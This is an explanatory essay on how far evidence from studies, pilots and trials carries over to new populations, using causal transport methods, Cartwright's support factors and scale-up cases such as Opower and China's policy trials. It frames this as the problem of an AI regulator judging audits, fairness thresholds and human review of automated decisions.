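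The smallest diagram for which a finding cannot be carried over is easy to recognise in AI oversight. A hidden trait, such as motivation, influences both whether a firm gets itself tested and whether its system fails, and a difference mark points to failure. Bareinboim and Pearl construct two imaginary worlds to prove that no formula exists for carrying the finding over. In an AI-testing version of their example, no firm's system in the study country fails in everyday use in either world, and half fail when an experimenter decides which firms are tested. In the second country, every system fails in everyday use in both worlds. If that country made the test compulsory, half of the systems would fail in one world and all of them in the other. Every figure a regulator could have collected beforehand is the same in both worlds, so no calculation from those figures can give the right answer in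 both.

A failure to carry a finding over is not always final. Bareinboim and Pearl's proofs allow any variable to change any effect by any amount, so an analyst who can defend a stronger assumption, for example that the test halves failures in every firm, may still get an answer. Measuring another trait or adding a second study can also help. Pearl complains that the usual way of pooling studies, a weighted average, amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". With a diagram for each study, an analyst could instead combine the effect of testing on appointments from one country with the effect of appointments on failures from another.

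The theorem cannot be used to check whether the diagram is correct. If the regulator leaves motivation out, the algorithm returns the transport formula, which gives 3.2 instead of the true 1.2, with no sign of the error. Bareinboim and Pearl state that their analysis assumes enough background knowledge to identify, at least qualitatively, where the two populations may differ. The analysis also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, but a regulator with 140 firms has to estimate them.

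### The same assumptions without a graph

Many statisticians express these ideas through *potential outcomes*, which are the result a system would have with the test, Y(1), and the result it would have without the test, Y(0). Nobody sees both for the same system at the same time. To carry an average effect over to a target population, an analyst needs a sound experiment and two further assumptions.

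*External unconfoundedness* means that among systems with the same recorded traits, there is no link between being studied and the size of the effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | z, studied] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | z, target]

*Overlap* means that every kind of system in the target population had some chance of being studied:

P(studied | z) > 0 for every z in the target population

*Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) says the assumption of no hidden link is probably the most important one. This assumption requires data on every trait that both differs between the populations and changes the effect. The regulator can ignore a trait that does only one of these. For example, if volunteers are mostly in the capital but the test works equally well everywhere, the regulator doesn't need data on location.

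An analyst can check overlap for the recorded traits by looking for kinds of system with few or no studied cases, or for cases with extreme weights. External unconfoundedness is not testable, because it concerns how the test would have affected firms that nobody studied. The regulator could still inspect some random non-volunteers and compare their failure rate with that of untested volunteers of the same type. A gap would be a warning, but the absence of one would prove little, since motivated and unmotivated firms might fail equally often before a test and respond to it differently.

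*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) says that overlap commonly fails because some units are hard to recruit or reach, or because the experiment took place somewhere else. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 firms would never let a tester in. Reweighting can't correct for their absence, because no volunteer represents them. For each point by which the effect is smaller in those 300 firms than in the other 700, an estimate based only on the 700 is 0.3 points too high.

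One response is to narrow the target population. *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) does this when applying an HIV trial to a separate group of American women. It drops the men from the trial, which leaves 367 patients, and then excludes from the target group women whose count of a certain immune cell was higher than any in the trial. The result applies to fewer people but relies less on guesswork. A regulator could similarly limit a rule to the kinds of firm it has studied.

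### An HIV trial and its other patients

The same trial, ACTG 175, provides an example of a full correction. It enrolled American patients at an intermediate stage of HIV infection and randomly assigned them to one of four treatments. Lee, Ghosh and Yang (2022), in *Transporting survival of an HIV clinical trial to the external target populations*, compared 522 patients who took both the drugs zidovudine and didanosine with 532 who took zidovudine alone. They wanted to know what the combination would do for patients at an earlier stage.

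The two groups of patients differed most in their CD4 count, the number of certain immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood, which falls as the disease advances. The average was 351 in the trial and 546 among the early-stage patients. Only 11% of trial patients were above 500, compared with 52% of the early-stage group. The groups therefore overlapped, but only thinly at some CD4 counts. Lee and colleagues adjusted for CD4 count, earlier intravenous drug use and other traits that predict the course of the disease. They describe the assumption that no other differences mattered as "not verifiable but plausible".

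*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2026) reports that, in the trial, the combination raised the share of patients who went two years without death or serious progression of the disease by 13 percentage points. For the early-stage patients, the estimate was 10 points. To judge how far an unrecorded trait could shift that estimate, Yang and colleagues used a finding from *Beyond reweighting* that the unexplained difference between two sites was often no larger than the difference in measured traits, once both were on a standardised scale. The measured traits had moved the estimate by 3 points, so a hidden trait of similar strength would put the true gain between 7 and 13 points.

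By the same rule of thumb, the regulator with the motivated managers would report 3.2 points with a range from 0.1 to 6.3, which includes the true 1.2. But the regulator shouldn't rely on this. The laboratories in *Beyond reweighting* differed through many small accidents, and *Beyond reweighting* warns that the pattern may not hold when one study recruits differently from another. Volunteers differ from other firms in this kind of systematic way.

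Yang and colleagues rate even the HIV estimate as only exploratory, because the analysis was done after the trial ended. If the traits, the model and the range for hidden traits had been set in advance, the estimate would count as supporting evidence, but not primary evidence, since nobody randomised the early-stage patients.

### Fairness thresholds and AI ratings

AI researchers have only recently started to use these methods. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) considers, as an example, whether a change to a language model's internal activity that makes it more honest on one set of prompts would also work on other prompts or in other models. According to the paper, researchers who study the insides of models have mostly not adopted the available tools. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*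 (2026) demonstrates the methods on a simulated experiment about whether AI helps programmers find defects, with the programmers' experience as the effect modifier.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to a regulator's problem, because it concerns the pass mark of an audit. It studies audits of automated decisions, such as credit scoring, about people in different parts of a city. The audit score rises when two people have similar merits but the one living where more members of a legally protected group live gets the worse decision. This sometimes happens by chance under a fair system, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where.

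The researchers simulated cities in which they knew whether the system was fair. They set a threshold that about 5% of fair cities would exceed by chance when decisions didn't cluster by area. They then applied it to fair cities where decisions did cluster, for harmless reasons such as local job markets. The threshold wrongly flagged 21.0% of these cities when the auditor knew the true geography and merits, and 9.2% when the auditor had to estimate them. Calculating a new threshold for each city reduced these figures to 6.2% and 3.4%.

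Jafta and colleagues picked two of the simulated cities to show the problem clearly. The borrowed threshold was 0.0441. City A was fair but scored 0.0468, so it was wrongly flagged as unfair, although a fair system there could easily score that high. City B passed with a score of 0.0405 despite being unfair, although a fair system there would rarely exceed 0.0396. Auditing more people would not have solved this. Even with 1,600 residents per city instead of 800, the borrowed threshold wrongly flagged 17.8% of fair cities where the auditor knew the geography.

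The procedure for setting a threshold carries over from city to city, but the threshold itself does not. With estimated geography, however, the procedure detected only 22.4% of unfair cities, compared with 27.4% for the borrowed threshold. It also requires someone to decide in advance how much variation between areas is legitimate, and no data can settle that. In one comparison, allowing for finer local variation cut the detection rate from 46.6% to 14.6%.

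*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) deals with human ratings of AI answers. Companies often pay online workers to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe or helpful. These workers tend to be younger and more educated than the general public, and some refuse to rate the most disturbing material. The average rating may therefore misrepresent what the chatbot's users would think of its answers.

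The correction combines two methods. One trains a model to predict human ratings, partly from scores by a language model told to answer as a person of a certain age or background. The other reweights the real ratings to match the target group of raters and answers. The estimate is then

average predicted rating in the target group + weighted average of (actual − predicted rating) in the rated sample

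The second term corrects the predictions where they differ from real ratings. Statisticians call such an estimator *doubly robust* because it remains valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

In tests on two collections of chatbot conversations, the researchers calculated ranges that should have contained the true average 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 93% of the time on the first collection and 86% on the second, compared with 66% and 40% for the best earlier method. Ranges based on a plain average of the human ratings never contained it. The tests were partly artificial, because a language model supplied the "human" ratings in the first collection and the researchers simulated which ratings were missing in both.

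Guerdan and colleagues also assume that people with the same recorded traits would rate the same answer alike in both groups, which is external unconfoundedness again. Their method corrects for who rates the answers and which answers they see, but not for the choice of chatbot.

### Can anyone draw the graph for AI?

A sceptic could accept the mathematics and still call it useless for AI, because suppliers disclose little about their systems and change them often, and nobody has an agreed list of what makes an outside test work. Open-ended chatbots are also difficult to test because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out, what a user types next may depend on the model's last answer, the interface design and the task. A tester can assign a probability to every possible conversation, but real conversations may not follow those probabilities.

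A regulator who doesn't draw a graph still makes assumptions. If she announces that the test cuts failures by 6.3 points, she assumes that no difference between the volunteers and the market affects the result. If she reports 3.2, she assumes that compliance staff are the only difference that does. Even if she declines to generalise, she has to decide whether to require the test, and that decision rests on some belief about what it would do in the other 860 firms. Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and suspect that this is because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

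This reply shows that assumptions are unavoidable, but not that any particular graph is right, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. A regulator who is unsure can draw several graphs and check whether they lead to different decisions. Suppose the test is worth requiring if it cuts failures by at least 1 point. The figures of 6.3, 3.2 and 1.2 all meet that threshold, so the regulator can require the test without settling which graph is correct. If the threshold is 2 points, the decision depends on how many managers are motivated to act on the results, and the regulator should find that out before writing the rule.

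## Can knowing why a measure worked replace a representative sample?

The regulator in the last example could adjust its result for compliance staff only because somebody knew that they mattered. Some philosophers and economists conclude that policymakers should spend less effort perfecting trials and more learning how a measure produces its effect. If they are right, a regulator that understood a few hand-picked cases well enough could tell without a random sample where else the measure would work. Other economists doubt that anyone understands causes that well without a great many trials.

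The dispute matters for a common type of AI rule. Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve each automated loan decision before it takes effect, and wrongful refusals fall by half. A regulator is considering the same rule for every organisation that automates decisions about people. The regulator has one hand-picked case and a fairly good idea of why the measure worked there.

### Two nutrition programmes

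In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher of science Cartwright (2012) separates three claims that people often confuse: that a measure works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish that it works somewhere, but a policymaker needs to know whether it will work for us.

Cartwright's main example is a pair of programmes that the World Bank funded to reduce child malnutrition. The first, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, covered rural districts with about 9 million people. It combined extra food for children with health care and lessons for mothers on feeding them well. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the same districts. Bangladesh then adopted the model. According to Save the Children UK, after six years malnutrition was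 as common in the programme's areas as outside them, although carers in the programme's areas knew more about nutrition.

Two things seem to have gone wrong. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of its usual meals, which went to someone else in the household. And many of the mothers who took the lessons did not decide what their children ate, because men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh and, in a sizeable minority of households, the mother-in-law runs the women's side of the home.

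Cartwright thinks the same principle probably held in both countries, but that "teach mothers and hand out food" misdescribed it. A better description is that a child's nutrition improves if the child gets more food than before, and if the person who learns about nutrition also controls the household's food and puts the child first. In Tamil Nadu, mothers filled that role and the project's food came on top of normal meals. Neither was generally true in Bangladesh, so the success in Tamil Nadu was poor evidence that the project would work there.

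This example contains both things Cartwright wants policymakers to look for. A measure's *causal role* is what it contributes to producing the effect. A *support factor* is a condition the measure needs to have its effect. For instance, a television left on can burn a house down, but only if there is also, say, faulty wiring and flammable material. In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright asks for evidence that the measure can play the same causal role in both places, and that at least some people in the new place have a complete set of support factors.

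To find the support factors, policymakers have to ask how the measure worked in the original place. Hardie and Cartwright (2012) call this "horizontal search" in *Evidence alone is not enough*, a summary of their book on evidence-based policy. For example, smaller classes raised test scores in a Tennessee trial, but the trial result doesn't show that a state needs enough good teachers and classrooms to copy the policy.

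Horizontal search is easier after a failure than before one. An evaluator of the Bangladeshi programme found the role of mothers-in-law described in existing anthropological research, so the planners could have known about it. But they would have had to pick it out from all the other differences between the two countries, most of which did not affect children's nutrition.

### What a trial's average leaves out

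Researchers usually report the result of a randomised trial as an average effect. Cartwright writes the outcome for each participant as

outcome = baseline + b × measure + other causes

where "measure" is 1 for participants who received it and 0 for the rest, and b is the measure's effect on that participant. A trial estimates the average of b. Support factors determine the size of b for each participant, so the average depends on how many participants had which combination of them.

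Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, point out that the average effect found in a trial describes only the people in that trial. Even for them, it is an estimate that chance can make too high or too low, because randomisation doesn't make the two groups identical in any one trial. The average also doesn't show how the effect varies from person to person. An average gain of 5 points could mean that everyone gained 5, or that half gained 20 and the other half lost 10.

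A measure has the same average effect in two populations only if their support factors have the same net effect on average, which Deaton and Cartwright think is unlikely. They cite 29 estimates of how school attendance changes when governments pay families on condition that their children go to school. Most were positive, but they ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The payments work in many countries because parents want the money, don't strongly object to schooling, and have a school nearby. Where there is no school, the payments can't raise attendance, even if many trials have succeeded elsewhere.

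Repeating a trial is no substitute for understanding why it gave the result it did. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, because he has fed it every morning, until at Christmas he wrings its neck. A randomised trial on the earlier mornings would have confirmed the chicken's belief, because the data from those mornings didn't show why the farmer was feeding it.

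Deaton and Cartwright accept that a single randomised trial can refute a general theory, show that a treatment can work, or estimate the average effect in a population from which researchers drew the participants at random. But they argue that although randomisation lets researchers measure an effect without knowing its causes, anyone who wants to use the result elsewhere needs to know them. They make the same point about reweighting and about Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula.

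In *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009), the econometrician Imbens defended randomised trials against an earlier paper by Deaton. Imbens prefers a credible estimate for part of a population to an unreliable one for all of it, and considers a randomised trial the best evidence of cause and effect wherever one is feasible. He imagines California officials considering cutting class sizes by 10%. They have a randomised trial from Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools that uses a cut-off in class size, and a Connecticut study that relies on natural variation in the number of pupils. The Connecticut study comes closest to California's circumstances, while the Tennessee trial gives the most trustworthy evidence of cause and effect. None of them shows what the cut would do in California, but Imbens would change his expectations somewhat after a positive result in any of the three.

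Imbens accepts that results from one place are less likely to hold elsewhere in economics than in medicine. A vaccine that prevents infection with one strain of HIV in the United States will probably work against that strain in Africa, but a school reform that succeeds in England may not suit American schools. He recommends running experiments in places that differ as much as possible. With enough experiments, researchers could estimate how the effect changes with factors such as average income, and predict it for a new place without fully explaining why.

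The two sides therefore agree that one trial in one place settles little, and both want to know how effects vary. They disagree about whether researchers can learn this mainly from more trials. In *Comments On*, a reply to Deaton and Cartwright, Imbens (2018) was still "more sanguine" than they were about the growing use of experiments. His remedy, more trials, would be expensive for AI oversight. Regulators seldom run even one randomised trial of a rule, and they would need a series of them in very different organisations.

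Imbens also suggests a way to test an explanation of why something works. In an example about price caps, researchers build a model of household demand from Connecticut data and use it to predict the result of a randomised trial in Tennessee. If the prediction fails, they shouldn't use the model for California. The regulator could test its explanation of the bank's success in the same way, by using it to predict the result in a second organisation before looking at that result.

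### The extrapolator's circle

Even a correct explanation of the bank's success wouldn't be enough, because the regulator also has to know that the same process would operate in other organisations. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the resulting problem the *extrapolator's circle*. To show that the target resembles the study case in the relevant way, a researcher seems to need to know already how the measure works in the target, which would make the study case unnecessary.

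*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) shows that a researcher may need to know whether two populations differ in how common a trait is, in how strongly it changes the measure's effect, or in whether the measure and the outcome are connected at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first of these differences. For example, extra teaching might help pupils keep up in one country but expose them to ridicule and lower their marks in another. Adjusting for the number of pupils who get extra teaching would then make the prediction worse.

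Steel's answer, in the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the study population. They then compare the study population with the target population only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ, preferably at a late step that the whole effect has to pass through. If this late step responds to the cause in the same way in both populations, differences earlier in the chain can't have blocked the effect.

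*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, describes Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould. They caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers couldn't deliberately expose people, so they compared how the three species process the poisons. The early steps were similar, but only mice then detoxified the product very effectively. In rats, the product bound to DNA and led to a characteristic mutation, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Rats were therefore a better guide than mice to how aflatoxins affect humans.

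The researchers reached this conclusion without observing the whole process in a living person, so the method seems to escape the circle, although the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether it did so even in this case. They could judge that aflatoxins probably cause cancer in humans, but they couldn't estimate precisely how much cancer they cause. The method also depended on finding the right late step, because comparing that one step would miss any other route by which aflatoxins could cause cancer.

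Khosrowi raises a more serious difficulty for policymakers, who usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed, and the question was whether the poison had caused cancers that doctors could already see. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country because people hung them over their beds. In a second country where nobody has nets, no existing data can show whether people would hang them up or fish with them. Handing out nets there to find out would be a new study in the target, and it would make the first study unnecessary.

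Khosrowi suggests that other kinds of evidence can partly solve this problem. Researchers can test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and ask people what they would do with a net. The answers may be wrong, since people misjudge their own behaviour or say what will get them a free net, and even accurate answers won't show how many infections the nets would prevent. Still, they could reveal that many people in the second country would use the nets for fishing.

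A measure can also change the conditions that made it work. Trott repeats Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first, almost everyone benefited. But two crops required faster harvesting, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring poorer villagers, who lost their wages and the feasts and bonuses that had kept them loyal. Even if someone had traced every step in the village before the project, their account would have described a system that the project then ended.

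### Cases chosen on purpose

If the aim is to test an explanation, a random case may be a poor choice. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that people can generalise from a single case, contrary to common belief, and recommends looking for *critical cases*. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. It picked one workplace that followed all the safety regulations, rather than a sample of workplaces. If workers had brain damage even there, workers at less careful firms probably had it too.

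That workplace was a *least-likely case* for brain damage, meaning one where the claim being tested was least likely to hold. If a claim holds even there, it has strong support. In a *most-likely case*, where everything favours the claim, success is unsurprising but failure seriously weakens it. Flyvbjerg's example is William Foote Whyte's study of a Boston slum that, according to the theories of the time, should have been socially disorganised. Whyte found that the community was well organised.

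This reasoning works only if the clinic finds damage. If it had found healthy workers at the model workplace, it would have learned little about careless workplaces. The reasoning also requires the clinic to have correctly judged where damage was least likely. A workplace with excellent ventilation might use far more solvent than its competitors, and damage there would then be weaker evidence of damage elsewhere.

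Critical cases are only one way of choosing deliberately. Seawright and Gerring, whose objection to very small random samples came up earlier, distinguish seven types of case selection. Applied to human review of automated decisions, they could look like this:

| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Typical | An office where errors fell by about as much as its staffing would lead one to expect |
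| Diverse | A bank, a hospital and a benefits office, to cover the range of uses |
| Extreme | The office whose reviewers overturn the most decisions |
| Deviant | A well-staffed office whose reviewers still miss most errors |
| Influential | The office whose removal from the data would change the overall result most |
| Most similar | Two branches of one bank, only one of which lets reviewers overrule the system |
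| Most different | A bank and a hospital with little in common except powerful reviewers and few errors |

Most of these choices require some knowledge of the cases the researcher does not study closely. An office is typical or deviant only in comparison with others, so a regulator who has seen only one office can't tell which it is. Seawright and Gerring note that these background cases are often important in case studies, even though researchers bring them in informally.

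Researchers also don't always choose cases as carefully as their reports suggest. Gisselquist writes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development Considerations for Case Selection* that political scientists quite commonly admit to picking cases for practical reasons and working out the justification afterwards. A regulator could likewise call its only volunteer a critical case. That claim is more believable if the regulator wrote down beforehand what it expected to find and which result would change its mind.

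### Geddes's warning and the replies

Geddes's retests of three well-known studies, mentioned earlier, show the risk of one kind of deliberate selection, picking cases because of their outcome. One retest concerned economic growth. Scholars had looked at fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments kept trade unions weak, and concluded that this helped growth. When Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries, she found little connection between repressing unions and growing quickly. The original scholars understood their cases well and had a plausible account of how weak unions attract investment, but this did not protect them from the error.

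Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept much of this criticism on behalf of qualitative researchers. They argue that selection bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise, because it can distort their explanation of the cases they study. For example, someone who studies only extreme cases may build an elaborate explanation from the peculiarities of those cases and overlook a simpler cause that operates in all cases.

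But they also think some critics apply the warning too broadly. In another retest, Geddes applied Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolutions to Latin America, although Skocpol had limited it to agrarian states that had never been colonies. A counterexample from outside the population a theory is meant to cover doesn't refute the theory. This defence is fair only if the theory's author set the limit in advance, since anyone can rescue a theory by excluding the countries where it fails.

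Another reply is that case researchers not only compare causes with outcomes across cases but also look inside each case for traces of how one event led to the next. This evidence doesn't depend on how common the pattern is elsewhere, but it can be hard to judge. As a partial solution, Wang (2026) proposes in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* to use detailed features of an outcome as evidence of its cause. Suppose the bank reverses a loan refusal, and the file contains an employee's note that the system misread a payslip. The note makes it likely that the human review caused the reversal, rather than, say, a software update in the same week.

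Evidence of this kind could have helped in the dispute about growth. If weak unions attracted investors to South Korea, the investors might have said so in letters or minutes. Such documents would support the explanation for South Korea, but wouldn't show that weakening unions raises growth in developing countries generally.

### A human reviewer for every automated decision

The regulator can now take a closer look at its bank. The reviewer's causal role is to notice a wrong decision and change it before it harms anyone. This requires at least four support factors:

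- Time: the reviewer has long enough to read the file.
- Authority: the reviewer can overrule the system without asking a manager.
- Information: the reviewer sees the applicant's documents and not just a score.
- Incentives: the reviewer doesn't lose a bonus or annoy the boss by disagreeing with the system.

A reviewer needs all four factors in the same case. Suppose reviewers at an insurance company have enough time for half of the decisions and authority over half of them, and the other two factors are always present. If both halves are the same decisions, the rule can work in half of all cases. If reviewers have time only for small claims and authority only over large ones, it can't work in any. A survey with separate questions about time and authority would show 50% for each in either situation.

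The bank volunteered, and its reviewers are experienced loan officers who have 20 minutes per file, see every document and can overrule the system. This makes the bank a most-likely case for the claim that human review would reduce wrongful decisions in most organisations. A benefits office where reviewers have one minute per file and a daily quota is a least-likely case.

How much each case can prove depends on how probable the result would be if the claim were false. Suppose the regulator initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. It expects errors to fall in the bank with a probability of 95% if the claim is true, and 70% even if it is false, because conditions there are so good. For the benefits office, it puts the probabilities at 40% and 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives these results:

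| Case studied | Errors fall | Errors don't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run bank | 58% | 14% |
| Overworked benefits office | 89% | 39% |

The bank's success therefore raises the regulator's confidence only slightly, from 50% to 58%. If review had failed there despite all four support factors, the regulator would have had good reason to drop the rule or look for a fifth factor. It might have failed, for example, because people tend to accept a computer's answer even when they have time to check it. In the benefits office, the regulator expects review to fail, so it would learn little from a failure but much from a success.

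The percentages are the regulator's own judgement, and they could be wrong if the reviewers' success depended on a support factor the regulator missed. If the benefits system's mistakes were glaring, such as recording a pensioner's age as 7, a reviewer could catch them in ten seconds. Success would then not show that reviewers under pressure can catch subtle errors. Before relying on the result, the regulator should read some of the files to see what kinds of error the reviewers caught.

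The regulator may also have records of scandals in which a human reviewer approved a harmful decision. Geddes's warning applies here too, because nearly all of these reviewers may have been short of time, but so may the reviewers who prevented a scandal. A single case can still show why a review failed. Suppose an email shows that a reviewer spotted the error and objected, but a manager told them to approve the decision anyway. That reviewer had enough time and information to catch the error but lacked the authority to stop the decision. The regulator can add authority to its list of support factors without any sample, although it doesn't know how many other reviewers lack authority.

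For organisations that don't yet have reviewers, the regulator faces the same problem as the country without bed nets, because there are no records of how their reviewers behave. It can still check some of the links by looking at workloads, job descriptions and what staff see on their screens. It could also give employees a set of files with planted errors and count how many decisions they overturn. Overturned decisions are a reasonable late step to compare, because a reviewer can't correct a decision without changing it. The test would miss one other effect of review, since developers may build a more careful system if they know that someone will check its output. Employees who know they are being tested will also probably read more closely than they would in their normal work.

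The regulator must then decide which organisations to visit. It still needs a random sample to estimate what share of organisations have all four support factors, because neither studying the bank further nor visiting only volunteers would show this. It can ask each sampled organisation how many minutes a reviewer would have per file and who could overrule the system, which takes much less work than running a trial in each one.

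The regulator could also supply the support factors itself. Cartwright argues that policymakers should create the mix of conditions in which a measure does most good, rather than reproduce the mix in a trial. The rule could therefore give reviewers at least ten minutes per file and a written right to overrule the system. But supplying a support factor may not be enough. The Bangladeshi programme supplied food, which its measure needed, and families used it to replace meals instead of adding to them. An employer could likewise undercut a ten-minute minimum by having reviewers answer the phones while the file is open.

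## What happened when pilots in other fields were extended?

A *scale-up* extends a measure from a trial to all the places or systems it was intended for, as when a regulator takes a rule tried at one bank and applies it to every organisation. Governments and companies have scaled up many measures in energy, medicine and education. In a few cases researchers could compare the early sites with later ones, and the effect was often, but not always, smaller at the later sites.

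The economist John List and colleagues have given several reasons why effects shrink when a pilot is extended. The trial may have found an effect by chance. Its participants may have been unusually responsive, or the people running it may have worked unusually hard. A measure can also change the wider market once everyone adopts it, for example by using up the supply of trained staff. Each problem needs a different remedy. Repeating a trial would usually expose a chance finding, but repeating it with the same kind of volunteers would reproduce any error caused by unusual participants.

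### Home energy reports

The American company Opower produced letters that compared a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. Electricity companies paid to have the letters sent to their customers. By February 2013, 58 electricity companies had tested them in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101.

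The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten trials but by 1.26% in the later ones. The first ten had seemed a good basis for prediction because they covered 508,000 households around the country, and Allcott had data on traits such as income, house size and type of heating. Allcott adjusted for the differences between households in two standard ways, but the predictions were still too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

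The adjustments did not help. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones left the prediction at about 1.7%. The other method, which assumed that the effect changes linearly with each trait, raised it to about 1.9%. More homes in the later sites had electric heating, and those homes had saved more in the early trials, so this method predicted larger savings although actual savings fell.

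Allcott found several reasons for the decline. Electricity companies often wrote first to their heaviest users, who had more to cut and looked worse beside their neighbours. If the letters worked, the company extended them to other customers. On average, each new group saved 0.09 percentage points less than the previous one at the same company. Starting with the heaviest users made sense on a limited budget, but it made the early results a poor guide to how much other customers would save.

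The differences between companies seem to have been mostly unplanned, since neither Opower nor its first clients knew much about where the letters would work best. Companies with richer, more environmentally minded customers were more likely to sign up, and those customers also responded more strongly. Investor-owned companies mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked and states had tightened their energy-saving rules. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they took less notice of the company's advice. The company traits Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in savings between early and late sites.

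A few randomly chosen sites would have given a better estimate than the first ten did. Savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across the 111 sites, so the average of two sites drawn at random would typically miss the overall average by about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.4 points for the first ten.

Even all 111 sites are not a random sample of the country. Applying their average saving to the 882 large American electricity companies gives a total saving of $1.80 billion in the first year. Adjusting for known differences between companies lowers the total to $1.45 billion, and unmeasured differences could still make that estimate wrong.

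The Opower data don't support replacing randomised trials with cheaper, non-randomised methods in a wider range of places. Allcott found that a randomised result borrowed from other sites was more accurate than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself. *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in data from 44 trials in developing countries. Non-randomised estimates were about right on average, but their error varied so much between studies that even an infinitely large study couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. A regulator worried about its volunteers therefore needs a sound trial among better-chosen firms rather than a simple before-and-after comparison across the market.

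### Surgery at the best hospitals

In the Opower trials, the people receiving the measure differed between sites. In surgery, the skill of those operating can matter just as much. Carotid endarterectomy is an operation to treat hardening of an artery in the neck. Two large trials in the 1990s found it relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. As Allcott recounts, Wennberg and colleagues (1998) then studied a much broader set of hospitals and found significantly higher death rates at those outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at some of these hospitals.

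A difference in skill can reverse a recommendation. In an invented example, the operation prevents five strokes or deaths per 100 patients over several years but causes two at the trial hospitals, so patients there gain on balance. At a hospital where it causes six, patients would be better off with drugs, even though the trial was sound and the operation works on the artery in the same way.

Hospitals that host trials are better than others in some ways and worse in others. Allcott compared the 1,265 American hospitals that had hosted a trial of surgery or radiation with those that hadn't. The trial hospitals were much larger, had more advanced equipment and lost fewer patients to heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. But they had more complications, possibly because they treated sicker patients, and patients gave their doctors and nurses lower ratings for communication. A new operation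 might therefore do better at these hospitals than elsewhere, while a measure that depends on explaining medicines to patients might do worse.

An AI regulator would face the surgeons' problem if a leading laboratory did the outside testing in its pilot and ordinary consultancies then tested everyone else's systems. If the consultancies missed half of the faults, the wider programme would work less well than the pilot, even if the systems were exactly like those in the pilot.

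### Policy trials in China

China's central government often tries a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such trials since 1980. The published version (Wang and Yang, 2025) reports the same main findings.

In 80.7% of the trials, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. If officials had picked sites at random, this would have happened about half the time. The government body that guides national reforms asks for representative sites, so Wang and Yang looked for reasons officials didn't choose them.

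Local leaders who took part in successful trials were more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more trials when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, their ministry assigned 28.8% more trials to that province. Career incentives and these personal connections could together explain nearly half of the bias towards richer places in where trials were held. Sites were also less representative when local governments could volunteer than when the central government assigned the sites.

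Local governments also tried harder during a trial, spending almost 5% more on the policy area being tested. Wang and Yang found no such increase in other places when the policy became national, so the trial had tested the policy together with extra spending that most places never provided.

This would do less harm if the central government allowed for it when judging the results. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at lucky events unrelated to a policy's merits. For example, a county's income from converting farmland depends partly on how steep its land is and on national interest rates. Doubling a test site's land income through such luck raised the chance of national adoption by 2.9 percentage points, which would not have happened if the government had discounted the luck. The chance also rose when someone with more to gain from promotion replaced the local leader during the trial.

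Wang and Yang estimate that the policies' effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller outside the test sites after national adoption. The estimate is rough because many things affect growth and the sites were not chosen at random. It also can't separate the part of the drop due to the choice of sites from the part due to extra effort, since richer places also tended to have more ambitious leaders.

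One reform, which let provinces manage counties' finances directly instead of through cities, shows how the choice of test sites can hide losses. The early test counties were mostly richer ones, which grew faster under the reform, while poorer counties did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that extending it everywhere would have had an average effect of about zero. The trial later moved to poorer counties, and the government ended it in 2015 without extending the reform nationwide.

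### When someone else runs the measure

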